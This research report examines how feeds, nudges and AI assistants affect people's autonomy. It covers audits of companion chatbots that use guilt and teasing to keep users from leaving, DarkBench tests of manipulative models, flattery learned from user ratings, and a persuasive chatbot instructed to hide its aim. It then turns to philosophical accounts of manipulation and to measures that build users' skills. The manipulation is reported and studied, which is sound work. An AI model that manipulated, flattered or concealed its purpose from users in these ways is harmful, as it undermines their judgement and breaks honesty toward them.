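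On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and a few described grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used such pressure.

In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Pleading and guilt kept people for about 42 seconds.

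Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight in the evening. Conversational interfaces can exploit this politeness in a way that a cookie pop-up cannot.

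People stayed little more than a minute longer, in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Regular users might be more attached to a companion, or they might learn to ignore its pleas to stay. The audit also cannot show that companies intended the pressure. Several of the apps offer role-playing characters, many created by users, and a clingy character may be following its script.

A company that ran A/B tests on session length would still keep these farewells. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that tested for retention might drop them.

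*DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 language models for manipulative behaviour, using 660 prompts that covered six kinds of dark pattern and other models to judge the replies. Because the prompts were written to provoke manipulation, the test can compare how models react to the same provocation, but it cannot show how often people encounter manipulation in ordinary use.

### Approval, subscriptions and advertising

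Developers of assistants train their models partly on what people say they like, for example by asking them to rate replies. Surveys might improve feeds that rely too heavily on clicks, but people's stated preferences can also mislead developers. Cheng's participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so a model trained on such ratings would learn to flatter. People who rate a reply immediately also cannot yet know the consequences of following it, such as whether a friend will still be angry next week.

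The incentive to prolong conversations depends partly on how a company earns its money. A company that sells advertising can show more ads in a longer conversation. One that charges a fixed monthly fee has less incentive, because each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue. It still needs customers to renew, however, and people say they are more likely to return to an assistant that agrees with them.

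The companion apps give only weak evidence about advertising. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements and had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, but Chai also carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such farewells. All five sold paid extras. Flourish had neither advertisements nor paid extras, but its purpose also differed from that of the others, so its business model may not be the only reason it used no manipulative farewells.

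Advertising could also affect an assistant's answers. A page of search results shows labelled advertisements next to other links, so the user can compare them. If a sponsor influenced which pension products an assistant recommended, the user would see only the recommendation. Keeping advertisements outside the answer would avoid this problem, but the provider would still have an incentive to keep people talking to the assistant.

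### When relying on an assistant helps

Assistants can also improve people's judgement. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI did this by disagreeing with them, so assistants need not flatter their users. The woman on the bus could ask an assistant for the best arguments on both sides of the pension tax and get in a minute what might otherwise take her an evening to find. Xu and colleagues write that companion apps have given isolated people meaningful support.

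Delegation can also free people to think about something else. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that people have always relied on tools such as writing and numerals, which often reorganised mental work without weakening it. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, where people let the tool evaluate a claim as well as gather the facts. If the woman lets an assistant summarise a 200-page bill and spends the time she saves deciding what she thinks of it, she may deliberate more than she would have alone. Shaw and Nave, however, mention an observational study in which doctors who used AI during colonoscopies may have become worse at detecting problems without it.

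Whether assistants help or harm depends largely on how often they are wrong and whether users find out. As assistants become more accurate, checking routine answers makes less sense, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an answer. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a user who checks everything spends 40 minutes for each error she finds. If one in 200 is wrong, she spends almost seven hours.

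Feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong advice, but people seldom get feedback on political questions. Someone who reads a misleading summary of a pension bill, for example, won't see an unexpected charge on their bank statement that alerts them to the error.

Errors also matter more when everyone relies on the same assistant. If Condorcet's 101 voters, each right 60% of the time, all copied an assistant that is right 95% of the time, each voter would be right more often, but the majority would be right only 95% of the time, down from about 98%. Real voters are never fully independent, so the actual loss would be smaller, and there might be a gain. Using different assistants would help, provided they did not make the same mistakes.

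## When does influence through design violate a person's autonomy?

Experiments can show how much a design changes what people do or believe, but not whether the change violates their autonomy. All judgement relies on cues, and every choice has to be presented in some way. A woman who sees her cousin's name on a post about pensions is influenced by it, but a phone call from the cousin would influence her too, and few people would object to the call.

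Philosophers usually divide autonomy into two parts, which *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) calls competence and authenticity. Competence means having the abilities that practical reasoning requires, such as memory, planning and self-control, and authenticity means acting on motives and values that are one's own. *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence* (Niker, Felsen and colleagues) also requires that decisions be free from undue outside influence. Psychologists can measure an influence, but calling it "undue" is a moral judgement.

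The speed of a person's thinking does not determine whether an influence violates their autonomy. Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p*, give the example of someone who takes a new phone out of his pocket during a conversation. His friend instantly believes that he has a new phone, and her belief is rational even though she has not deliberated.

Philosophers can define what would count as a loss of autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology causes one.

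### Five accounts of what goes wrong

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) identifies the problem as hidden influence. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting them. A psychiatrist who advertises on a health website is probably not manipulating anyone. It would be different if software showed the advertisement to people it had identified as probably depressed, at the times of day when they felt worst.

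This account distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, both of which are usually open. It also explains why manipulation can harm people even when it benefits them. If an app secretly steers someone into eating well, she becomes healthier but no longer understands her own behaviour. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could justify this harm.

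Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can happen in full view. He considers a car dealer who appeals to a customer's pride. If manipulation had to be hidden, the dealer would not be manipulating a customer who saw through him. Susser and colleagues can reply that he tried to manipulate her and failed. That reply does not work for Klenk's other example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but they still give her doubts.

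Klenk proposes that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and do not care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, extends this to software, which may have no intentions, by asking why the software uses the method it does. YouTube's "watch next" system selects videos because they keep people watching, whether or not the videos give them a reason to watch. A/B tests for engagement select designs in the same way.

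The drawback of Klenk's account is that a great deal of ordinary influence counts as manipulation, including much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong, but he acknowledges the risk of applying the label too widely. His account therefore needs a separate theory of when manipulation is wrong.

In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), James Williams, a former Google strategist turned philosopher, starts from people's own goals and compares digital services to a navigation system that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place. A service can distract people from what they are doing now, from the life they want to lead, or from the reflection they need to decide what they want. This explains why people complain about apps whose methods they fully understand. But not every distraction is a loss, since someone who opens an app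 to read the news may be glad to end up talking to an old friend.

*Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, treats the issue as one of freedom, which requires both self-government and the absence of domination. The book describes a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. On this account, a company's power can be objectionable even if the company has not yet misused it. The book also objects to designs that work on people's emotions, such as messages from the language app Duolingo that show its mascot in tears. It notes that few people mind these messages, because learning a language is worthwhile.

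Schwengerer's *Promoting Vices* is about designs that people like. He defines trust as an unquestioning attitude and argues that people trust a website more than they should when it is quick and easy to use. They then become careless, which makes them easier to manipulate. Too little trust is also a fault. A newspaper may be reliable on football results and poor on science, so a careful reader trusts one section more than the other. Schwengerer's argument can apply even if a designer only wanted to make a site convenient, but only if ease of use raises trust enough to matter.

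### Why influence on belief is different

A nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise, but people cannot usually choose what to believe. Someone who sees overwhelming evidence that it is raining cannot help believing it, and this does not make her less free. Piedrahita and Vermaire therefore propose a separate definition of a doxastic nudge, meaning a nudge that affects belief. It has three conditions:

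- A change in a person's circumstances makes her more likely to hold a belief.
- She keeps rational control over that belief.
- The strength of the reasons she receives does not explain the effect.

Suppose a political campaign hires a much-loved actor to read its advertisement. His willingness to read it is weak evidence that the message is true. But the campaign hopes that his reassuring voice and the kind characters he has played will persuade people far more than that evidence should.

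Influence that leads people to a true belief is not necessarily acceptable. Thomas Grundmann imagines a journalist covering a murder trial who prints very unflattering photographs of the defendant to persuade his political supporters that he is guilty, which he is. Grundmann thinks her readers might gain knowledge this way if she uses such methods only to promote the truth. Piedrahita and Vermaire disagree, because the readers' belief comes from a bias that the photographs exploit, which leaves the readers little control over how they reached it.

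Nudges can also help people respond to evidence they already have. If an irrelevant feature of a page confuses readers, removing it may let them draw the right conclusion for good reasons. Piedrahita and Vermaire call this an "enabling nudge".

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way design can affect people's thinking. He argues that people treat the feeling that everything makes sense as a signal to stop investigating. This usually saves time, but anyone who can create that feeling without the understanding can get people to stop too soon. A conspiracy theory does this by offering one explanation for many events. A fluent summary from an AI assistant might do it too, even if every sentence is true.

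In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that likes, shares and follower counts offer one simple measure of success, which can replace people's various aims in talking to each other, such as to inform, to understand and to amuse. Someone might begin posting about pensions to warn her parents' friends and end up writing whatever gets the most likes. Lindström's team showed in an experiment that likes can speed up posting, but did not test whether they change people's aims. Researchers could test this by hiding the scores from a random group of new users and later asking all of the new users what they hope to achieve.

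### Testing the accounts on four designs

The accounts lead to different verdicts on the same designs. The table shows what each seems to imply about four versions of the woman's situation. The philosophers have not judged these cases themselves, so the verdicts are this report's applications of their definitions.

| Does the design violate or threaten her autonomy? | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Williams | Rubel and colleagues | Schwengerer |
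|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Infinite scroll:** she knows the feed is endless and means to stay ten minutes, but stays an hour | Probably not | Manipulative | Yes | Yes, if it exploits compulsion | No |
| **Like count:** the app shows a genuine count beside a news item to raise engagement | No | Manipulative | No | Probably not | Yes, if she trusts it too much |
| **Default feed:** a ranked feed suits her for now, but the company can change it at will | Probably not | Manipulative, if tuned only for engagement | No | Yes, if she cannot easily leave | Yes, if ease makes her careless |
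| **Chatbot:** it gives true arguments for one side and hides its purpose | Probably | Manipulative, if it chose them only because they work | Yes, if she wanted both sides | Yes, if it exploits limits in her reasoning | Yes, if she trusts it too much |

When a woman loses an hour to infinite scroll, the feed mainly weakens her control over her time. It affects her epistemic autonomy only if the lost hour also leaves her with less time or energy to check what she reads. Williams would judge the same feed differently for different users, because it can defeat one person's plans and suit another's.

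A like count is harder to judge because it can be real evidence. In the earlier example, 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones reached 10,000 likes, until bought likes and a ranking that favoured anger raised the figure for false claims to 55%. If the woman initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, seeing 10,000 likes should raise her confidence to 75% (0.6 ÷ 0.8) before that change, but only to about 52% (0.6 ÷ 1.15) after it.

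If she becomes 75% confident in both cases, her confidence is rational in the first but about 23 percentage points too high in the second. By Piedrahita and Vermaire's definition, only the second count is a doxastic nudge. She cannot tell the two apart from her screen, though the company may have the data to do so.

The default feed raises a concern about the company's power that is separate from concerns about the feed's effects. Even if the ranking serves a user well today, the company could change it tomorrow without asking her, as X did when it changed its weights between August and December 2026. A newspaper editor can also change the front page overnight, but readers can switch papers more easily than someone can leave a platform that all their friends use. The charge that the company dominates its users is therefore stronger when leaving is harder, and weaker when users can take their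 contacts elsewhere or choose another ranking.

The default feed is also not necessarily a doxastic nudge, even if it greatly affects what the woman believes. Piedrahita and Vermaire point out that someone nudged into choosing the vegetarian dish in a cafeteria will then believe that she chose it. She has ordinary evidence for that belief. Similarly, a default may determine which article the woman reads, and she may then respond sensibly to its contents. A definition based only on her response leaves out the influence of whoever selected the article.

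### A chatbot that tells only part of the truth

Selection matters even more when a chatbot argues for one side. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), Klenk describes tuning generative AI for effective influence as a possible future use. Hackenburg's team did this when they used a reward model to choose persuasive replies. On Klenk's account, such a chatbot could be manipulative even if all its arguments were good, just as a politician would be if she used sound arguments only because they won votes.

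That verdict seems too strict if the arguments help people reach a well-informed view. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) focuses on the effect instead of the motive. He notes that a car manufacturer can mislead customers by advertising its safety award without mentioning that a rival has won a more credible one. On his definition, an AI statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think.

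Researchers could approximate those conditions by giving a random group both sides of the pension debate and several days to consider them. Suppose the woman's support for the tax starts at 50 out of 100 and would fall to 45 under such conditions. A one-sided chatbot that moves her to 35 has misled her, but one that moves her to 44 has brought her closer to her own considered view, even though it presented only one side. *ASSERT* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, similarly treats a selective answer as a misleading omission if it creates a materially false impression, but does not count mere incompleteness as deception.

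Telling people a chatbot's purpose tests how much its influence depends on concealment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The control group saw no notice, a second group saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions. The instructions revealed which side the chatbot would take, how it would try to persuade people, and that it had been told to hide its aim.

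The chatbot moved opinion towards its side by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, 13.1 points in the group that saw only the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw both the label and the instructions. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added little information. All participants had also read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. Knowing a campaign's general aim may therefore not be enough to make people alert to its methods.

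These results fit Susser and colleagues' view that hidden influence matters, but they do not show that half of the original effect was manipulation. Learning from the notice that the chatbot was hiding something may have made people reject good arguments as well as bad ones. Susser and colleagues would probably regard much of the influence behind the remaining 6.3 points as open, whereas Klenk could still call it manipulative because of how the chatbot chose its arguments.

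### Can a nudge give people reasons?

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges engage people's reasoning rather than bypass it, because they give reasons to mental processes that evolved or developed to respond to reasons. For instance, people can reasonably take a default as a recommendation. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge may itself threaten autonomy, because it deprives people of good reasons for acting.

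His argument works well against critics who treat every use of a shortcut as irrational. But a nudge can give someone a reason and still affect her more than that reason justifies. Piedrahita and Vermaire observe that almost anything provides some reason, and that a person who needs iron has a slight reason to eat her car. They point out that opt-out systems have increased organ-donor registration more than official appeals have. If a default worked only as a recommendation, it should not be more effective than an explicit recommendation. Inertia probably explains part of the difference.

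Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises another difficulty for Levy. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is not a good reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that the mental process misfires in such cases, but he then needs to explain how a misfire differs from a proper response.

Parmer agrees with Levy that people can reason well when someone nudges them. For example, one sensible rule is to do nothing when you know too little to make an informed choice. People who follow this rule will often keep a default, and they can abandon the rule when they see a better way to decide. But a company that expects them to reason like this can choose a default that serves its own interests. The company then exploits their ability to guide themselves, so a user can reason well and still be manipulated.

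### If every choice needs some arrangement

Sunstein argues that choice architecture is unavoidable, which means that nobody can reasonably demand that designers have no influence at all.

Designers can avoid particular kinds of influence. A company has to choose which post comes first, but it does not have to rank posts by how likely they are to draw angry replies, estimate when a user feels lonely, or reset the feed after she has changed it. It could ask her which order she prefers.

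Klenk's account shows how two designs can differ even when they look the same. Two cafeterias might both put fruit at the front, one because customers said they wanted to find it quickly and the other because it found that this arrangement brought in the most money. If sweets became more profitable, only the second would have a reason to move the fruit. Inspecting the counters before then would not reveal this difference, so an assessment of a feed should also look at how the company chooses and revises its design.

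Sunstein thinks a design can be objectionable even though some arrangement is unavoidable. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This standard covers many deceptive layouts, but Klenk considers it too broad in one respect, because people often have good reasons to respond quickly and without reflection. A shouted warning about a car, for example, gives someone such a reason without asking her to deliberate.

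### Thinking for oneself with help from others

Another objection is that people who insisted on thinking alone would know less, because well-founded beliefs depend on trusting others. But none of the main accounts of autonomy requires people to think alone. Susser and colleagues say that autonomous people always live in social settings, which teach them to value independence and give them options to choose from. They also do not expect people to reflect on every decision, only to be able in principle to endorse their motives if they did. Niker and colleagues count what other people say as part of the evidence an autonomous person responds to.

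Niker and colleagues discuss Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. Pat sees his son's children flourishing with unmarried parents, but he cannot reconsider his belief. This limits his autonomy, even though he formed the belief himself and it fits his other values. A woman who changes her mind about pensions after listening to a trustworthy economist may be more autonomous than Pat, although she relies more on someone else.

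The quality of people's reliance on a source depends on whether they can notice when it fails. Buijsman and colleagues contrast AI with a shovel, whose damage a user can see or feel, and with a medical scanner, whose common faults radiologists learn to recognise. AI systems often fail without comparable warning signs, so users do not know when to slow down and check.

Some losses of skill do not threaten a person's autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues think a programmer may reasonably give up some ability to write code alone if she achieves more with an AI assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. Losing the ability to make political judgements seems closer to this loss of control, because those judgements involve deciding what matters as well as finding facts.

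Accurate help can also leave people's ability to judge claims for themselves unchanged. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it. They may therefore be no better prepared for when the assistant makes a mistake.

### Whether protecting autonomy is paternalist

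Critics of regulation can accuse its supporters of paternalism, because regulation requires someone to decide that another adult's choices are not really her own. A person may enjoy an endless feed, prefer a friendly chatbot or not want to examine her political beliefs. Protecting her from these choices could replace her judgement with that of an official or a philosopher.

The charge is strongest against rules that aim at correct beliefs or healthy behaviour. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that persuasion towards good ends, such as better health or learning, may still use manipulative means. Tarsney argues that an AI should not, for example, hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe, because its developers or regulators would then be promoting their own beliefs and values. His standard avoids this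 problem because it depends on what people themselves would think under semi-ideal conditions, with enough time and information.

Even this standard needs judgement, because somebody has to decide which information is relevant and how much time is enough. People's preferences may also have formed under the influence that critics want to assess. Rubel, Castro and Pham describe someone who grows up in a closed religious community and comes to accept its narrow view of how to live. No outsider now stops her from leaving, but the community has limited what she can imagine wanting. Years of using a feed might affect some people's preferences in a milder way. But if critics dismiss every satisfied user's opinion for this reason, no evidence from users could count against their criticism.

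One way to limit that danger is to let people compare designs before asking what they want. The people who tried Netflix without autoplay could make this comparison, and they disagreed about whether to turn it back on. Letting each viewer keep her preferred setting would respect both decisions, whereas banning autoplay or making it compulsory would override one group's choice.

Enabling nudges also have an advantage because they help people act on reasons they already have. But Piedrahita and Vermaire warn that even these nudges can be patronising or take away chances to develop a skill. If an app always removes misleading cues before a user sees them, she may judge well inside the app without learning to notice such cues elsewhere.

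## Measures that help people think for themselves online

Researchers have looked for measures that improve people's ability to judge for themselves, rather than only protecting them within one app. Some measures teach skills, and some help people change how their own phones are set up. Others change the service itself but are meant to leave judgement to the user.

### Skills people can take with them

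The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff popularised the term "boost" for an intervention that builds a person's skill at judging or at managing their surroundings. A nudge instead changes the choice in front of someone. If a website stops putting reliable news first, the benefit of that nudge ends at once, but a reader who has learned to check a source can do so on any site. A boost also needs the person's cooperation, so it is hard to use secretly. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* treats boosts of this kind as the same thing as Sunstein's "educative nudges", which inform people instead of exploiting their inertia.

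Lateral reading is a boost that helps people judge an unfamiliar website by checking what others say about the organisation behind it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers evaluate websites. The fact-checkers soon left the page to look for other sources, while the historians and students tended to stay on it, and an official-looking logo often misled them. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, cite studies in which lessons in lateral reading improved people's accuracy, though learners still relied on weak signs of credibility. They also note that the benefits of information literacy lessons fade without reinforcement.

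Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that asking people to look up a false story online could make them believe it more, especially when the search engine returned poor sources. Lateral reading, which means checking a claim against other sources, therefore depends on good information being easy to find.

People don't have time to check everything they see online. Checking 300 posts a day for one minute each would take five hours. Critical ignoring means deciding what not to read, for example by muting poor sources, skipping clickbait and setting fixed times for the news. Scharfbillig and colleagues recommend it as a way to manage attention but note that it does not directly make beliefs more accurate. People could also use it to shut out everyone who disagrees with them, so they need some skill at distinguishing poor sources from those they simply disagree with.

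Inoculation prepares people to recognise manipulation by showing them a weakened example and explaining the trick. For example, a short video might explain how a false dilemma works, so that viewers recognise one when a post tells them they must either oppose a pension tax or want old people to starve. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran videos like this as advertisements on YouTube in 2022. In a test question asked within a day, viewers were about five percentage points better than a control group at identifying the technique. The gain was small but inexpensive to achieve, and it was measured among ordinary YouTube users.

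The effect of training people to spot manipulation can fade quickly. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied *Bad News*, a game in which players learn manipulation techniques by using them. Players still rated false news as less reliable three months later if the researchers had tested them regularly. Without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The tests probably served as practice, so a single lesson may need refreshers.

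Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a recent study that compared nine measures under the same conditions, including inoculation, accuracy reminders and fact-checks. Nearly all improved both what people believed and what they chose to share. Simple media literacy tips were among the most effective.

### Learning to spot a targeted advertisement

In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) tested a boost against psychological targeting. They showed British women aged 18 to 40 ten beauty advertisements from Matz's experiments, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked them which ones targeted their own personality. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

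In the first experiment, 284 women completed a short questionnaire and learned how their score compared with other people's. Those who had answered questions about extraversion then judged 90% of the advertisements correctly, while those who had answered questions about technology judged 64% correctly. The 90% probably overstates the first group's skill, because the feedback told them whether they counted as extraverts, and the researchers used the same label to mark their answers.

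A second experiment, with 544 women, withheld the feedback until after the test. Women who completed the extraversion questionnaire scored 83%, compared with 67% for those who completed the other questionnaire. Reading a description of extraversion made no clear difference (72% against 70%). This counts against transparency pages that only describe how targeting works, since people seem to need to apply the idea to themselves.

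Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested the women straight away, so how long the skill lasts is unknown. People can also spot an advertisement and still be persuaded by it. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, targeted messages kept their advantage even when people were warned. Some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the product suited them.

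### Rearranging one's own phone

Self-nudging means that people use choice architecture on themselves, for purposes they choose. In *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) suggest changing privacy defaults, blocking notifications for a while, or installing a browser tool that shows people whether their reading is as balanced as they would like.

One sec, a well-studied example, is an app that interrupts users when they try to open apps they have chosen to open less. It makes them wait, shows a message inviting them to reconsider and lets them cancel. In a six-week field experiment with 280 users, published in 2023, people decided not to open the app in 36% of their attempts. They also tried less often over time, and by the end they were opening the chosen apps 57% less.

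That figure applies to people who wanted to change and had installed the app themselves. The experiment also had no control group. Many people probably install such an app after a week of unusually heavy use, so their use might have fallen anyway. On its research page, one sec says that data come only from users who opt in and complete surveys at the start and the end, so people who soon deleted the app are probably missing. The study's first author is the company's lead scientist.

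The researchers also tested the app's three features separately in an online experiment with 500 people. The option to turn back had the largest effect, the delay had a smaller one, and the message inviting people to reconsider had none. The app may therefore work more by restoring a stopping cue than by making people deliberate.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) gives stronger evidence from a randomised trial. For six weeks, 269 people aged 13 to 17 had the app one sec installed. They interacted with social media more than 1.2 million times, or over 100 times a day each. The Authority tested prompts to reflect, prompts to plan and a short wait. Social media use fell significantly, most of all during school hours, and the teenagers did not feel that they were missing out.

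People may get used to the pause over time. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found that the longer people used one sec, the less often they tried to open their chosen apps, but the more likely they were to continue past the pause when they did. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use, since the absent-minded attempts had disappeared. But people would also continue more often if they had learned to tap through the pause without noticing it. Asking users at random moments why they had opened the app would help to distinguish these explanations.

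Self-nudging does not necessarily make people more confident that they can control their app use. The app Wellspent lets people set time limits and fills the screen with a prompt when they reach a limit. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* summarises a randomised trial in which users spent less time on their most problematic apps but felt no more capable of controlling their use.

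### Friction and warnings on the service

A service can slow people down before they share something. In 2020 Twitter began asking users who were about to share an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. Twitter reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, but this figure does not measure how carefully they read. In an experiment published the same year, Lisa Fazio asked people to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. This made them less willing to share false headlines but not true ones.

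A plain delay before sharing is less selective. Suppose users share 300 true posts and 100 false ones, and that 40% of the true shares and 60% of the false ones are impulsive. A delay that stops half of the impulsive shares leaves 240 true posts and 70 false ones. The proportion of false posts falls only from 25% to about 23%, so the delay mainly reduces sharing overall.

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, compared warning people about search results with both warning them and hiding the results. They recruited people with firm views on a topic such as school uniforms and showed each of them 12 search results, half on each side of the debate. Some people saw a label on results that supported their view, warning that people tend to favour information that confirms their beliefs. Others saw the same label, but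 the page also hid those results until they pressed a button.

In the second of two studies, with 307 people, results that agreed with a person's own view received 53% of clicks on an ordinary page, 41% when they were labelled and 34% when they were both labelled and hidden. But 56% of the people whose pages had hidden results never opened any of them, and many may have just done what was easiest without considering the warning.

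The researchers also attached unwarranted warnings to randomly chosen results. People still avoided these results when the page hid them, but seemed to disregard the warnings when the results stayed visible. This comparison matters most for autonomy because it suggests that people could disregard a mistaken warning but were still swayed when the page wrongly hid a result, although the difference missed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set. Neither design measurably changed people's opinions on the topic. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding content risks manipulating people, and prefer measures that strengthen users' skills and agency.

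### Choosing a ranking, and ranking across divides

Scharfbillig and colleagues call for users to be able to choose how posts are ranked, and suggest two ways to make this possible. Interoperability would let users apply outside ranking systems to a platform's posts. An "in situ" data right would let users ask another operator to serve them using the data the platform already holds. Bluesky, a smaller network, already lets people choose among feeds that other users have built.

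Defaults limit what letting users choose their ranking can achieve. If 5% of users choose a ranking that raises their truth discernment by 10 points, the average gain across all users is half a point. But the option also reduces the company's power over the other 95%.

A ranking can also reward approval from people who usually disagree. X uses this method for Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. Users write the notes and rate one another's, and software fits a model to the ratings. In simplified form, it is:

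r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r is the rating that the model predicts user u will give note n, and μ is the average rating across all notes. The term iᵤ measures how generously the user rates notes. The software infers fᵤ and fₙ, the viewpoints of the user and the note, from patterns in the ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for people's tendency to like notes from their own side. X publishes notes with a high iₙ.

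Suppose 90 people from one camp (f = −1) and ten from the other (f = +1) rate two notes from 0 to 1. Note A averages 0.9 in the large camp and 0.1 in the small one, while Note B averages 0.8 and 0.7. Note A has the higher overall average, 0.82 to 0.79. But if μ is 0.3 and everyone is equally generous, the model ranks Note B higher, with an iₙ of 0.45 against 0.2 for Note A.

Field results for community notes are mixed. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that notes make readers' beliefs more accurate and reduce sharing of the posts they correct, but have limited effects on engagement with misinformation. Many misleading posts never get a note, or get one only after most people have seen them. Cross-party approval is also an imperfect test of accuracy. If both camps share a mistaken belief about pensions, a note that corrects it will get low ratings from both.

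Taiwan's consultation platform vTaiwan applies a similar idea to discussions of proposed laws. Users cannot reply to one another's comments, which prevents hostile exchanges. The software groups people by opinion and shows where the groups agree. The resulting proposals are not binding. Both systems are used for specialized tasks, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if a whole feed ranked posts this way. Piccardi's experiment did change the order of posts in people's feeds, but it moved hostile posts down and did not reward agreement.

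### AI assistants that ask for a judgement first

An assistant could ask the woman on the bus what she thinks of the pension claim before giving its own answer. She would then notice if they disagreed, and she might learn more, because people tend to remember things they work out themselves better than things they read.

Churina and colleagues tested this idea with Althea, a fact-checking assistant they built. One group used a version that gave them a verdict with its sources. A second used a version that let them choose how to investigate a claim, showed them evidence in stages and invited a provisional judgement after each stage. A third group read unrelated news, and a fourth checked claims without Althea, using whatever websites and tools they liked. About ten days later, everyone who returned judged five new claims without help.

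| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea gives a verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Althea asks for the user's judgement | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Both versions of Althea helped people a great deal at first, but those who used either one were later no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. Even on claims they had already checked with Althea, their accuracy fell from about 85% to 58%. Those who had given their own judgements picked up broader checking habits, but these did not make them more accurate.

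The strong result for people who searched for themselves is less reliable because Churina and colleagues recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who did may have been the most motivated. They also gave their second session the lowest rating of any group, 3.5 out of 5, so a service that tested designs for user satisfaction would probably drop this one.

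The study is also not a clear test of withholding the answer, because the paper describes the second version of Althea in one place as giving no verdict and in another as giving one after the evidence. People used it in only one session, which is little time to acquire a skill.

*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once they had to work alone. Among the AI users, the 61% who mainly asked for solutions fell below their own earlier scores, while the 27% who asked for hints and explanations improved. Both groups had started at the same level, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints and explanations may have been more eager to learn. The paper also cites a large study in which AI designs that prompted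 reflection led to better unaided work afterwards than direct feedback did.

The trade-off matters less to someone who will always have a reliable assistant than to someone whose assistant sometimes fails without warning. The first person may value 84% accuracy today more than a skill she seldom uses.

### Users' responsibility or companies'

Critics object that boosts and self-nudges make users responsible for a problem that companies created. Scharfbillig and colleagues, several of whom have developed such measures, largely agree. They think that skills training helps modestly but that its gains are probably "dwarfed" by the effects of the engagement-based business model, and they call for systemic reform.

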